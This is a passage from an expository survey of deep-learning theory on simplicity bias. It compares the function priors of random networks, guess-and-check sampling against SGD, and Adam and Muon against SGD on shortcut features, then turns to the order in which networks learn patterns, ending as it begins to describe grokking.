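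In a deep tanh network with small initial weights, the signals for two different inputs become more alike from layer to layer. If the initial weights are large, the signals become less alike until they are unrelated, which physicists call the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues prove that the simplicity bias vanishes in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size, where the outputs for different inputs are independent and every function is equally likely. Real networks in the chaotic regime keep part of their bias.

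The main experiment used networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units. It compared two values of *σ*_w, which controls the spread of the initial weights. At *σ*_w = 1, the prior was almost the same as that of a ReLU network. At *σ*_w = 8, the bias was much weaker, and no function came up twice in 10^8 draws.

They then chose target functions of different Lempel-Ziv complexity. For each target they trained 1,000 networks, each with new random weights and a new random training set of 64 of the 128 possible inputs. They stopped training as soon as a network got all 64 right, then tested it on the other 64. They used a variant of SGD that picks difficult examples more often, because ordinary SGD often failed to fit these functions.

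On simple targets, the network with *σ*_w = 1 did much better than an unbiased learner, which picks with equal probability among the functions that fit the training data and gets half of the test cases wrong. The network with *σ*_w = 8 did significantly worse on the same targets, although it also fitted the training data perfectly. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks performed poorly on very complex targets. The function that training found most often at *σ*_w = 1 was usually simpler than the target, while the functions found at *σ*_w = 8 were typically more complex.

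To test the role of complexity without relying on a network's preferences, the researchers let the unbiased learner choose any function that fitted the training examples and whose complexity was within a set limit. With 100 training examples, 2^28 functions fit, few enough to check them all. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and it grew steadily as the limit rose above that. Raising the limit hardly affected the network with *σ*_w = 1, because it rarely found the more complex functions this allowed.

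### How steep the prior has to be

Mingard and colleagues estimate that at *σ*_w = 8 the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This preference is too weak to outweigh the far greater number of complex functions.

There are roughly 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*. As with the logistic map, if each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−*K*), this cancels the growth in their number and makes all levels of complexity about equally likely. If the probability falls more slowly, say as 2^(−*αK*) with *α* below 1, the total probability at level *K* grows as 2^((1−*α*)*K*). The table gives these totals, calculated from the formula and scaled to 1 at *K* = 20.

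| Probability of each function | Total at *K* = 20 | Total at *K* = 60 | Total at *K* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−*K*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^(−0.9*K*) | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| 2^(−0.65*K*) | 1 | 16,384 | about 270 million |
| Equal for all functions | 1 | about 10^12 | about 10^24 |

A factor of 10^25 spread over 128 bits of complexity corresponds to an *α* of about 0.65. Almost every function drawn from such a prior is complex. The measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat at *σ*_w = 1 and rose steeply towards complex functions at *σ*_w = 8.

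The figure of 10^25 is an extrapolation. The simplest functions never appeared in the sample at *σ*_w = 8, so Mingard and colleagues extended the measured curve downwards in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Networks with only four or five inputs, where the constant functions do appear, showed the same exponential rise, which supports the extrapolation.

A prior that is too steep would also be a problem, because the network would struggle to find complex functions when the data require them. The researchers could not test this because they found no way to strengthen the bias significantly.

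### Predicting what training finds

If the prior explains the outcome of training, it should be possible to calculate that outcome without simulating gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues did this with an approximate version of Bayes' rule:

1. As in the Occam bound, a function with an error rate of *ε* fits *m* random examples with a probability of about (1 − *ε*)^*m*. With 64 independent examples, this is about 4% for an error rate of 5%, and about one in 100 million for an error rate of 25%.
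2. At each level of complexity, take the five functions closest to the target and average these probabilities. The result is the likelihood, which depends on the target and the number of examples but not on the network. It peaks near the complexity of the target, and more sharply as *m* grows.
3. Multiply the likelihood at each level by the measured probability that a random network lands there, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

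The predicted distributions captured the main features of what 1,000 trained networks learned. This held for both values of *σ*_w, for targets from simple to complex, and for training sets of different sizes. Using only the closest function, or the closest 50, hardly changed the predictions.

The calculation is strong evidence about the source of the bias in this system because it uses nothing from the network except the prior. However, the agreement is only about the complexity of the functions found. Two methods can find equally complex functions that are still different, so the agreement doesn't show whether SGD and random sampling choose individual functions in the same proportions.

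The same paper looks for these patterns in images, using fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per layer. The researchers trained the networks on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs until they classified every training image correctly. Larger initial weights and more layers both led to more errors on new images. On MNIST, larger weights also made random networks produce labellings with higher critical sample ratios. When the researchers randomised 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had with binary functions. These systems are too large for the likelihood calculation, so the image results show that the bias and the error change together but do not repeat the successful prediction.

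### Simple, nearly constant or insensitive?

The experiments leave some doubt about which kind of simplicity matters. Random networks may mostly be biased towards functions that are nearly constant. Mingard and colleagues' perceptron theorem implies that about a tenth of random perceptrons with seven binary inputs give the same output for all but six or fewer of the 128 input combinations, compared with about 3 in 10^29 of all functions on those inputs. This bias is stronger in deeper networks.

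The choice of targets makes the problem worse. To obtain functions of varied complexity, Mingard and colleagues shuffled strings with different numbers of 1s. A shuffled string has low Lempel-Ziv complexity only if it contains very few 1s or very few 0s, and they acknowledge that this method heavily favours such strings. For a target with four 1s, the rule "always 0" is right 97% of the time. For simple targets, that rule would be a harder baseline to beat than the unbiased learner, whose accuracy is always 50%.

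However, near-constancy cannot be the whole explanation. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a smaller network on targets with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, and its error still rose with the target's complexity. Mingard and colleagues also tested a five-input function whose outputs are 0011 repeated eight times. Half of its outputs are 1s because the function copies one of its inputs. The network with *σ*_w = 1 learned it from 16 of the 32 input combinations.

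Lempel-Ziv complexity has a different weakness, shown by the function whose output string is 1001 repeated eight times. This function returns 1 when the last two inputs are equal. Its string is as repetitive as that of the previous function, which copies one input, but it never appeared in 10^8 random networks, and the trained network did not generalise well on it. Sensitivity separates the two functions better, at 0.2 for copying and 0.4 for comparing. On the parity of all five inputs, which has the highest possible sensitivity, the network did worse than guessing. However, networks with seven inputs learned both the comparison and parity when trained on 100 of the 128 input combinations.

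These cases fit the theorem of De Palma and colleagues that random ReLU networks are biased towards functions insensitive to small changes in the input. They also affect the interpretation of the experiment with larger weights, because the chaotic regime destroys the similarity between outputs for neighbouring inputs and so removes the preference for insensitive functions along with the preference for compressible ones. The worse predictions at *σ*_w = 8 therefore show that the network needed the lost bias, but not that the preference for short descriptions was the useful part of it. Mingard and colleagues found the same contrast between the two priors when they measured complexity by entropy or by the size of a logical formula, but insensitive functions are usually simple by those measures too.

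The account in terms of 2^*K* and 2^(−*K*) is also an idealisation. Lempel-Ziv scores for strings of 128 bits reached 179, although no such string needs a description much longer than 128 bits. The exact cancellation applies to an ideal measure of complexity, not to the nearly flat distribution measured at *σ*_w = 1.

Larger initial weights might also harm learning directly. They push tanh units towards the flat ends of their range, where gradients are small, and they can remove the stages of learning that small weights produce. Two results suggest that this is not the main cause. The prior, which contains no information about gradients, predicted the outcome about as well at *σ*_w = 8 as at *σ*_w = 1. Teney and colleagues also found a similar link between complexity and learning when they changed a prefactor instead of the initial weights, a method they chose to avoid side effects on training.

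The system's small size is a more serious concern. Seven binary inputs allow exact calculation, but they have none of the structure of language or photographs. The researchers point out that calculations for infinitely wide networks agreed with their results for small networks, so width is probably not decisive, but it is only one difference between these networks and a large modern model. For images, they relied on the critical sample ratio, which they note nobody had yet compared with other complexity measures on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

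### Two questions about generalisation

Mingard and colleagues limit their explanation to why networks that can fit almost anything generalise at all, which they call the first-order question. The second-order question is why one good network predicts better than another. Batch size, for instance, can change accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, which matters a lot in practice but is small compared with the difference between a useful classifier and a random guess. They accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own, particularly by letting the network learn new internal features, and that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases other than the simplicity bias of random networks.

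Because of this distinction, some apparent counterexamples, such as a modest improvement from a new training method, would not refute the theory. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the seven-input network which architecture is best for a task, or whether a weaker bias would sometimes be better.

### Tasks that suit a weaker bias

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such tasks by automatically optimizing the activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. They defined the function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so that it could be smooth, jagged or periodic. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out data. Each round used new random initial weights and a new split of the data,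 so the function had to work for more than one network.

The experiments measured the complexity of the trained networks by how much the output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. On four standard image collections, the activation functions found by the search gave little or no improvement over ReLUs. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended near the GELU, which researchers had already adopted by trial and error. When it started from zero, it found wave-like functions that worked about as well, so a ReLU-like shape is one good solution among others.

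The researchers then changed the task but kept the images. The network now had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten separate labels. ReLU networks did much worse on this version, and the learned activation functions clearly improved them. More complex networks were also more accurate, which was not the case in ordinary classification. A numerical output has to jump between arbitrary values when the class changes, which is difficult for a network that favours gradual changes.

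Results on tabular data were similar. On 16 classification datasets, ordinary ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time. Learned activation functions eliminated this difference, but they have many adjustable values and could help for reasons unrelated to complexity. Tuning a single prefactor in tanh networks is a cleaner test, and it also improved accuracy. The best results came from learning a separate function for each column, which produced sharp boundaries like those of decision trees. The most accurate level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well where it was low.

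Accuracy did not depend on complexity alone. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with numerical labels, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same complexity. Teney and colleagues warn that their search could improve generalisation through properties other than complexity, which they measured only after the search.

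In a test of shortcut learning, each image combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part was enough to predict the training label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy on the photographs stayed at chance (10%). An activation function designed for the photographs made the network rely more on them, but with enough further training it returned to relying mainly on the simpler digits.

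The last group of tasks involved arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 27. Networks often memorise the training examples for these tasks long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. Learned activation functions largely eliminated the delay, and on one addition task the network learned about ten times as fast as with ReLUs. One function trained on 22 arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs, on a score relative to the best accuracy or speed found on each task. For addition with remainders, the learned functions resembled sine waves whose frequency changed with the divisor. The targets repeat at regular intervals, so they are complex when measured by frequency but have short descriptions. The better activation function here favours this repetition, while the ReLU's preference for slowly varying functions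 hinders learning.

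## Experiments that compare training with random sampling and one optimiser with another

A network's prior over functions can predict how complex its trained functions will be. But gradient descent might still find better functions than random sampling does, even among equally complex ones. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise are so common among the weight settings fitting the data that almost any fitting method will find one. If such solutions are rare, gradient descent must favour them.

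The direct test compares networks trained by gradient descent with random networks of the same architecture that happen to fit the same training set. Any difference in test accuracy then comes from gradient descent. Random sampling is slow, since random guesses match 32 two-way labels about once in 4 billion tries. Researchers have therefore used tiny training sets, or replaced the sampling with a calculation or an estimate of volumes. Other experiments compare one optimiser with another. They can show that the path of training matters, but not how much of both optimisers' success comes from the architecture.

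### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues compared training with random sampling, function by function. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 ReLUs to separate odd from even digits, using 10,000 images from MNIST. They then recorded how it labelled 100 other images, and counted each pattern of 100 labels as one function. About 10^30 patterns are possible, and the network could produce any of them while still fitting the training data. They trained it a million times from new random weights, and stopped each run once the network labelled every training image correctly.

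For random sampling, they started with the Gaussian distribution that describes infinitely wide random networks. They conditioned it on the training data to get the Bayesian posterior, then drew a million patterns from the posterior.

The two methods gave very similar results. The same few tens of patterns made up 90% of the probability under both. Their probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of 10, although the average pattern has a probability of about 10^(−30). The 913 patterns that both methods found covered 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. SGD had a slightly higher average error, 1.88% compared with 1.61% for random sampling.

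The agreement also held for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, an LSTM trained on film reviews, and variants of SGD such as Adam. Adding max-pooling to a convolutional network made its most accurate pattern more probable under both training and random sampling. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that SGD makes a smaller difference.

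One reason for caution is that the calculation assumes infinitely wide networks, so nobody sampled real networks at random. Another is that it favoured networks with outputs near +1 or −1 on the training images, whereas guess and check only requires outputs on the correct side of zero. When the researchers required only the correct side, the correlation weakened but remained strong, possibly because this version needed a further approximation.

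The number of matching patterns also overstates the evidence. Some images were much harder than others, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so a pattern's probability is roughly a product of 100 separate error rates. The agreement therefore largely means that the same images were hard for both methods. Methods with similar error rates can also learn different functions. The neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks, had an error of 1.69%, but the patterns it produced covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

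### Guess and check on small sets of images

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis by drawing each network weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and keeping the networks that fitted the training data. They compared these with networks trained by SGD that had a similar loss after correcting for the size of the weights. The two groups had similar test accuracy, so the researchers argued that the bias of SGD is only a secondary effect.

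Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that these initial weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every training example is on the correct side of the boundary. The gradients then nearly vanish, and training stalls with the boundary still close to some examples. The size of the weights doesn't affect random sampling in this way, because multiplying a layer of their ReLU networks by a positive constant leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

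Peleg and Hein used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed. Chance is 50%, so the architecture alone removed about two thirds of the errors, and SGD removed almost four fifths of the rest. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, but SGD improved nearly all of them. Solutions as good as SGD's therefore made up a small part of the volume of weights that fit the data in this test.

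SGD improved as the networks became wider, but guess and check stayed about the same, as did the share of random networks that fitted the data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Extra layers always made guess and check worse, while SGD either got worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general. They used at most 32 training images, always from two classes, and deep networks are known to do well with more data.

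Chiang and colleagues reported that width also improves guess and check. Peleg and Hein reproduced this when they compared networks with similar losses under the original correction for weight size. They found the opposite when they used a correction based on how steeply the output changes with the input. They therefore rely mainly on the average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which needs no correction.

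### Proofs about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question in matrix factorisation. Guess and check here means drawing the matrices at random until their product fits the known measurements of a table within a set tolerance.

They proved that increasing the width makes guess and check worse, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. Each entry of the table is a sum over the hidden units. As the number of units grows, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measured entries does not help predict the rest. Gradient descent provably recovers the table in some of these cases, those with two linear layers, small initial weights and suitable measurements.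 According to Alexander and colleagues, this was the first proof that guess and check can be inferior to gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. In a product of many random matrices, the largest singular value grows relative to the others with each multiplication, so the product is close to rank 1. If the true table also has rank 1, a random product that fits the measurements is usually close to it, and the probability of failure falls at least in proportion to 1/depth. Experiments with 5 × 5 tables of rank 1 and 15 measurements showed both effects. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth with linear and tanh units.

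The result about width seems to conflict with the accurate predictions that Mingard and colleagues obtained from infinitely wide networks, but the two involve different kinds of input. Filling in a table amounts to giving the network inputs that have nothing in common. A very wide random network gives unrelated outputs for such inputs if it has the kinds of unit that the theorem covers, such as linear and tanh units. Images of digits resemble each other, and a wide random network gives similar outputs for similar images.

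The theorem about width keeps the tolerance fixed as the network grows, so it doesn't rule out that a stricter tolerance would make guess and check work. The theorem about depth covers only linear networks and rank-1 tables, and its random matrices are rescaled to keep the size of their product constant.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved an error bound for a ReLU network learner that picks uniformly at random from all weight settings within fixed limits that fit the data. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* closely matches the target. A larger network of width *W* and depth *D* can contain a copy of it in many ways. The unused weights have some freedom, and the copied weights can change slightly without much effect on the output, so the good settings fill a substantial volume. With *n* examples, the learner's error is at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants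 and logarithms.

For *w* = 10, *d* = 2, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 5, *wdWD* is 100,000, while the large network has more than 4 million weights. The guarantee therefore needs far fewer examples than the number of weights would suggest, but it's uninformative for 16 images. It also doesn't show whether gradient descent would do better.

Madhow and Wang extended the result to training sets with *m* wrong labels, which the learner must also fit. The limit becomes about *W*(*wD* + *m*)*d*/*n*. It is useful only if the share of wrong labels is well below 1/*W*, which is one in a thousand in this example.

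### Estimates of volume

Physicists have developed ways to estimate volumes too small to find by random sampling, and they call the logarithm of such a volume its entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these to a small network and a simple spiral-shaped dataset. Among weight settings with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with the network's depth.

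Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), used methods from molecular simulation on four tasks to estimate the volume of weight settings for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the settings that filled the most volume generally outperformed those that SGD found, which supports the volume hypothesis. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and had faded by a width of 1,000. The MNIST experiment used only 250 training images and a network with 362 weights.

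Pakman and colleagues suspected that these results differed from those of Peleg and Hein because of the amount of data. They estimated volumes for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Every weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so volume is a count of weight settings. Their base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights.

Let *g*(*A*, *Q*) be the number of weight settings that classify *A* training images and *Q* test images correctly. Nobody could check all 2^75,958 settings, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which estimates *g* from a random walk:

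1. Set every estimate of *g* to 1 and an update factor *f* to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and count the correct answers again. Call the new counts *A*′ and *Q*′.
3. Accept the change with probability *g*(*A*, *Q*)/*g*(*A*′, *Q*′), or always if this ratio is above 1. For example, if the new combination currently seems 1,000 times as common as the old one, accept the change one time in 1,000.
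4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by *f*, and record the visit.
5. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, clear the record, replace *f* with its square root and continue. Stop when the natural logarithm of *f* is at most 2^(−17).

At first, the walk mostly visits common combinations, which raises their estimates and pushes the walk towards rarer ones. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

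Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping regions. Each region had its own walk on its own graphics processor, and neighbouring walks occasionally swapped weight settings. The researchers considered only settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a 10-point range around the most common value. Even so, a single estimate for 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours.

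Among the settings with no training errors, the number at each test accuracy fell very steeply on both sides of its peak. A randomly chosen one would therefore almost certainly have a test accuracy near the peak, so the table uses the peak as the result of random sampling. Pakman and colleagues also trained the same networks with a version of Adam adapted to binary weights, using either the whole training set or small batches at each step. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the ratio of test errors under random sampling to test errors under whole-set training.

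| Base network | Random sampling | Gradient descent, whole set | Gradient descent, small batches | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 images | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 images | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 images | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 images | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 images | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.6 |
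| Fashion-MNIST, 600 images | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.4 |

Gradient descent's lead on MNIST with whole-set training shrank from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider network. The lead fell by more than half between 30 and 600 images in all 12 comparisons, although it grew again between 300 and 600 in four of them. They conclude that gradient descent's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

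This conclusion depends partly on how one measures the lead. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 MNIST images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as whole-set training, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell as the number of images increased. The deeper and wider networks showed the same contrast between the two datasets, so only Fashion-MNIST supports the conclusion by both measures.

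The number of images also can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the 250 MNIST images that Yang and colleagues used fall within the range where Pakman and colleagues found a clear lead for gradient descent. The size of the network relative to the data may matter more. Yang and colleagues had about 0.7 images per weight, while the base network had less than 0.01 even with 600 images. Width alone doesn't explain the difference, because the wider binary network did better than the base network under random sampling in five of six cases.

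Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 to make the counting possible, and don't present them as models of large-scale training. These networks can't give an input a weight near zero, and the size of their initial weights can't be varied, though Peleg and Hein found that it strongly affects gradient descent in ordinary networks. The largest training set Pakman and colleagues used is 1% of MNIST, so it remains unknown whether the gap would close with much more data. The close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images suggests that it might, but their calculation was for infinitely wide networks with continuous weights.

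### Adam and SGD

If volume alone determined the result, changing the optimiser would make little difference. Mingard and colleagues found only small differences between SGD and its variants, but their test images came from the same source as the training images. Larger differences appear when two features both predict the training labels and the test measures which one the network uses.

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, so a weight with small gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. In the simplest version of Adam, which ignores past steps, every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

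Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent with the simplest version of Adam for a two-layer ReLU network that classifies points in a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary bends around the left cluster. They proved that gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, so the network learns a straight boundary that does not depend on vertical position. With this version of Adam, the network also responds to the weaker vertical signal and learns a bent boundary.

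The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss, but the boundaries had the same shapes in an experiment with 5,000 points and an ordinary loss. The bent boundary improved test accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points.

The effect was much larger when the easy feature became misleading. Vasudeva and colleagues added a small coloured patch to MNIST images, red for the digit 0 and green for 1 and 2, and then swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with Adam classified 86% of the test images correctly, compared with 66.6% for the one trained with SGD. The SGD network also made the same prediction as a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

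In another test, each image had an MNIST digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit usually matched it. On the worst of the four combinations of digit and photograph, the network trained with SGD had an accuracy of 0.81% and the one trained with Adam 14.17%. Retraining only the last layer, on data in which the digit did not predict the label, raised these accuracies to 71.04% and 84.66%. Both networks had therefore already learned a lot about the photographs but hardly used it in their answers.

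Adam also did better on the worst group of examples in four standard image and text datasets, including one of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Vasudeva and colleagues don't recommend Adam for every purpose, because a preference for simple features can improve predictions on data like the training data.

### Muon and SGD

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It splits the matrix of proposed changes into components and gives them all the same strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that this makes training faster but removes a useful simplicity bias.

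In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the components of the data in turn, strongest first. Under spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon, all components grow together. A component's weight in each layer grows at a constant rate, so the product of its two weights is about *t*² after time *t*, and a component of strength *s* is complete at about time √*s*. Weaker components therefore finish first, with a component of strength 1 complete at about time 1 and one of strength 4 at about time 2. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that spectral gradient descent also learns all the heads of a simplified attention network together.

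They then tested full Muon on a convolutional network. They added one bright pixel to every MNIST training image, in a different place for each digit, so the network could use either the handwriting or the pixel to identify the digit. The network relied on the handwriting for longer when trained with SGD, and began to use the pixel earlier when trained with Muon. The researchers then moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. At the end of training, the network trained with SGD gave answers that matched the handwriting more often than the pixel, while the one trained with Muon matched the pixel more often.

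SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel when the training pixel was faint, but Muon's peak was higher when it was bright. SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which helps when that feature is the useful one and hurts when it is the shortcut. This also explains why Adam did better with the coloured patches, if the patch was the stronger signal there. However, stopping training at the peak requires test images without the pixel, which may not be available in practice.

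In the pixel test, at least, signal strength mattered more than simplicity in determining what SGD learned first. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned to recognise the handwriting first, even though checking the position of one pixel is a much simpler rule.

Another experiment tested whether a network finds a structure that several tasks share. The network had to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors. It had seven input domains, each with its own code for the numbers, and seven output domains. Each domain had its own linear layer, and all domains shared a 64 × 64 hidden layer. During training, each input domain appeared with only two output domains, so the network saw 14 of the 49 possible pairs.

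SGD and spectral gradient descent both learned these 14 pairs perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave the right answers for the 35 pairs left out of training. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, while the effective rank after spectral gradient descent was much higher. The task resembles matrix completion with connected observations. Because the 14 pairs link all the domains, a rank-4 solution that fits them must also be right on the other 35, but a higher-rank solution can store the trained pairs separately.

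Transformers showed a similar difference. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it learned to continue sequences with steps of −2, which were not in the training data, nearly as well as those with steps of 2. When trained with Muon, it did poorly on sequences with steps of −2. The transformer relied mostly on one attention head with SGD and used both more equally with Muon.

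On these tasks, SGD did better when the useful feature was the strongest or when one low-rank structure explained all the data, while Muon did better when the strongest feature was misleading. Muon can also learn rare features much sooner than SGD. Presenting the training data in a planned order did not restore the shared solution under Muon, but controlling the order in which Muon learned the weights helped.

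All these models are small. DeepSeek used Muon to train its V4 language model, but SGD is often unstable at that scale, so nobody can yet run the same comparison on large language models.

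## What networks learn first and which cues they rely on

Networks trained with SGD and Muon can fit the same images while relying on different cues. To find out which patterns networks learn, and in what order, researchers interrupt the training of ordinary networks and test them on data that separate one pattern from another. The theory of gradient descent predicts that networks usually learn strong components and low frequencies first, but most of its proofs cover simplified networks.

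### Regular examples before noise

The random-label experiment showed that networks can memorise noise. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks learn real data the same way. They trained 100 networks for one pass through the training images, each with new random weights and a new order of examples. Many images were classified correctly in almost every run, and others were misclassified in almost every run. When random noise replaced the images, how often each example was classified correctly varied no more than chance would predict. Real images therefore share patterns that a network finds within one pass, whatever its starting point.

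They then randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the network still got many training labels wrong, then fell as the network fitted the random ones. The critical sample ratio rose steeply in this later phase, so the network's function was becoming more complex. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, slowed memorisation of the random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

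A network can learn in this order without a special preference for simple functions. Thousands of examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while examples with random labels push them in different directions and largely cancel out. The experiment compares regular patterns with noise, so it doesn't show whether networks favor simple regular patterns over complicated ones.

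Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's performance a linear classifier, such as the perceptron, explains. The mutual information *I*(*F*;*Y*) is the average number of bits that the network's prediction *F* reveals about the label *Y*. The conditional mutual information *I*(*F*;*Y*|*L*) is the average number of bits that *F* still reveals about *Y* when the linear classifier's prediction *L* is already known. The part that the linear classifier explains is the difference, *I*(*F*;*Y*) − *I*(*F*;*Y*|*L*).

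Until the network became as accurate as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained most of the network's performance. On a task that separates the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five, it explained 80% at the end of this phase, whereas a random classifier of the same accuracy would explain only 31%. The amount it explained then stayed about constant as the network improved, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. The network's early decision boundary may still be intricate even though a linear classifier agrees with most of the network's predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't conclude that the boundary is flat.

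### Simple statistics before complex ones

Simplicity can also describe the information a network uses. The simplest statistics of a class of images are the mean value of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels, which measures how they vary together. Higher-order statistics describe combinations of three or more pixels.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, isolated these statistics by training a convolutional network on simplified copies of CIFAR-10 and testing it on the real images. Every run started from the same initial weights.

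| Training images | What the copy preserves | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one Gaussian distribution per class | Means and covariances only | about 50 |
| Images from one small generative network per class | Some higher-order statistics as well | about 1,000 |
| Images from a large generative model | Higher-order statistics more accurately | about 2,000 |

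For its first 50 training steps, the network gained no more accuracy from real photographs than from random patterns with the same means and covariances. A network that had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, went through the same sequence, so random initial weights are not the only cause of it.

A network can come to rely on more complex statistics of the data without learning a more complex function. Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a perceptron, whose decision boundary is always flat, so its function stayed equally simple throughout training. The direction of the boundary depended at first only on the mean of each class, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

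Two networks can be equally accurate while using different information. To test which information networks use, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them at intervals on artificial ones. If a network relies only on means and covariances, giving an image the means and covariances of another class should change the network's answer, and removing all other information should not reduce its accuracy.

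To test this, they first edited CIFAR-10 images as little as possible so that their means and covariances matched those of another class. A network unaffected by the edit would rarely assign an image to the new class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of convolutional network assigned over 40% of the images to it, compared with 10% for guessing. They also generated images that had the means and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. These images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to people, yet networks could often classify them early in training. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images with only the right means than on images that also had the right covariances.

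These tests change the statistics directly, so they give better evidence of what a network uses than comparing accuracy curves does. They also show that the early reliance is temporary, since accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below chance by the end of training.

For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the equivalent statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs of tokens and longer combinations. They generated text from these frequencies and measured how well Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, predicted it at different points in training. Performance peaked first on text that matched real text only in its token frequencies, then on text that also matched its pair frequencies. Both peaks came within the first few hundred steps, and performance then worsened until about step 1,000. It later improved again, probably because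 the models had learned to infer the frequencies from the text they were reading.

### Grokking

In these experiments, networks learn general patterns before they memorise examples, but grokking reverses that order. Alethea Power and colleagues, who named the effect in 2022, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, arithmetic in which whole numbers start again at 0 after 96. It answered almost all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do equally well on the other half.

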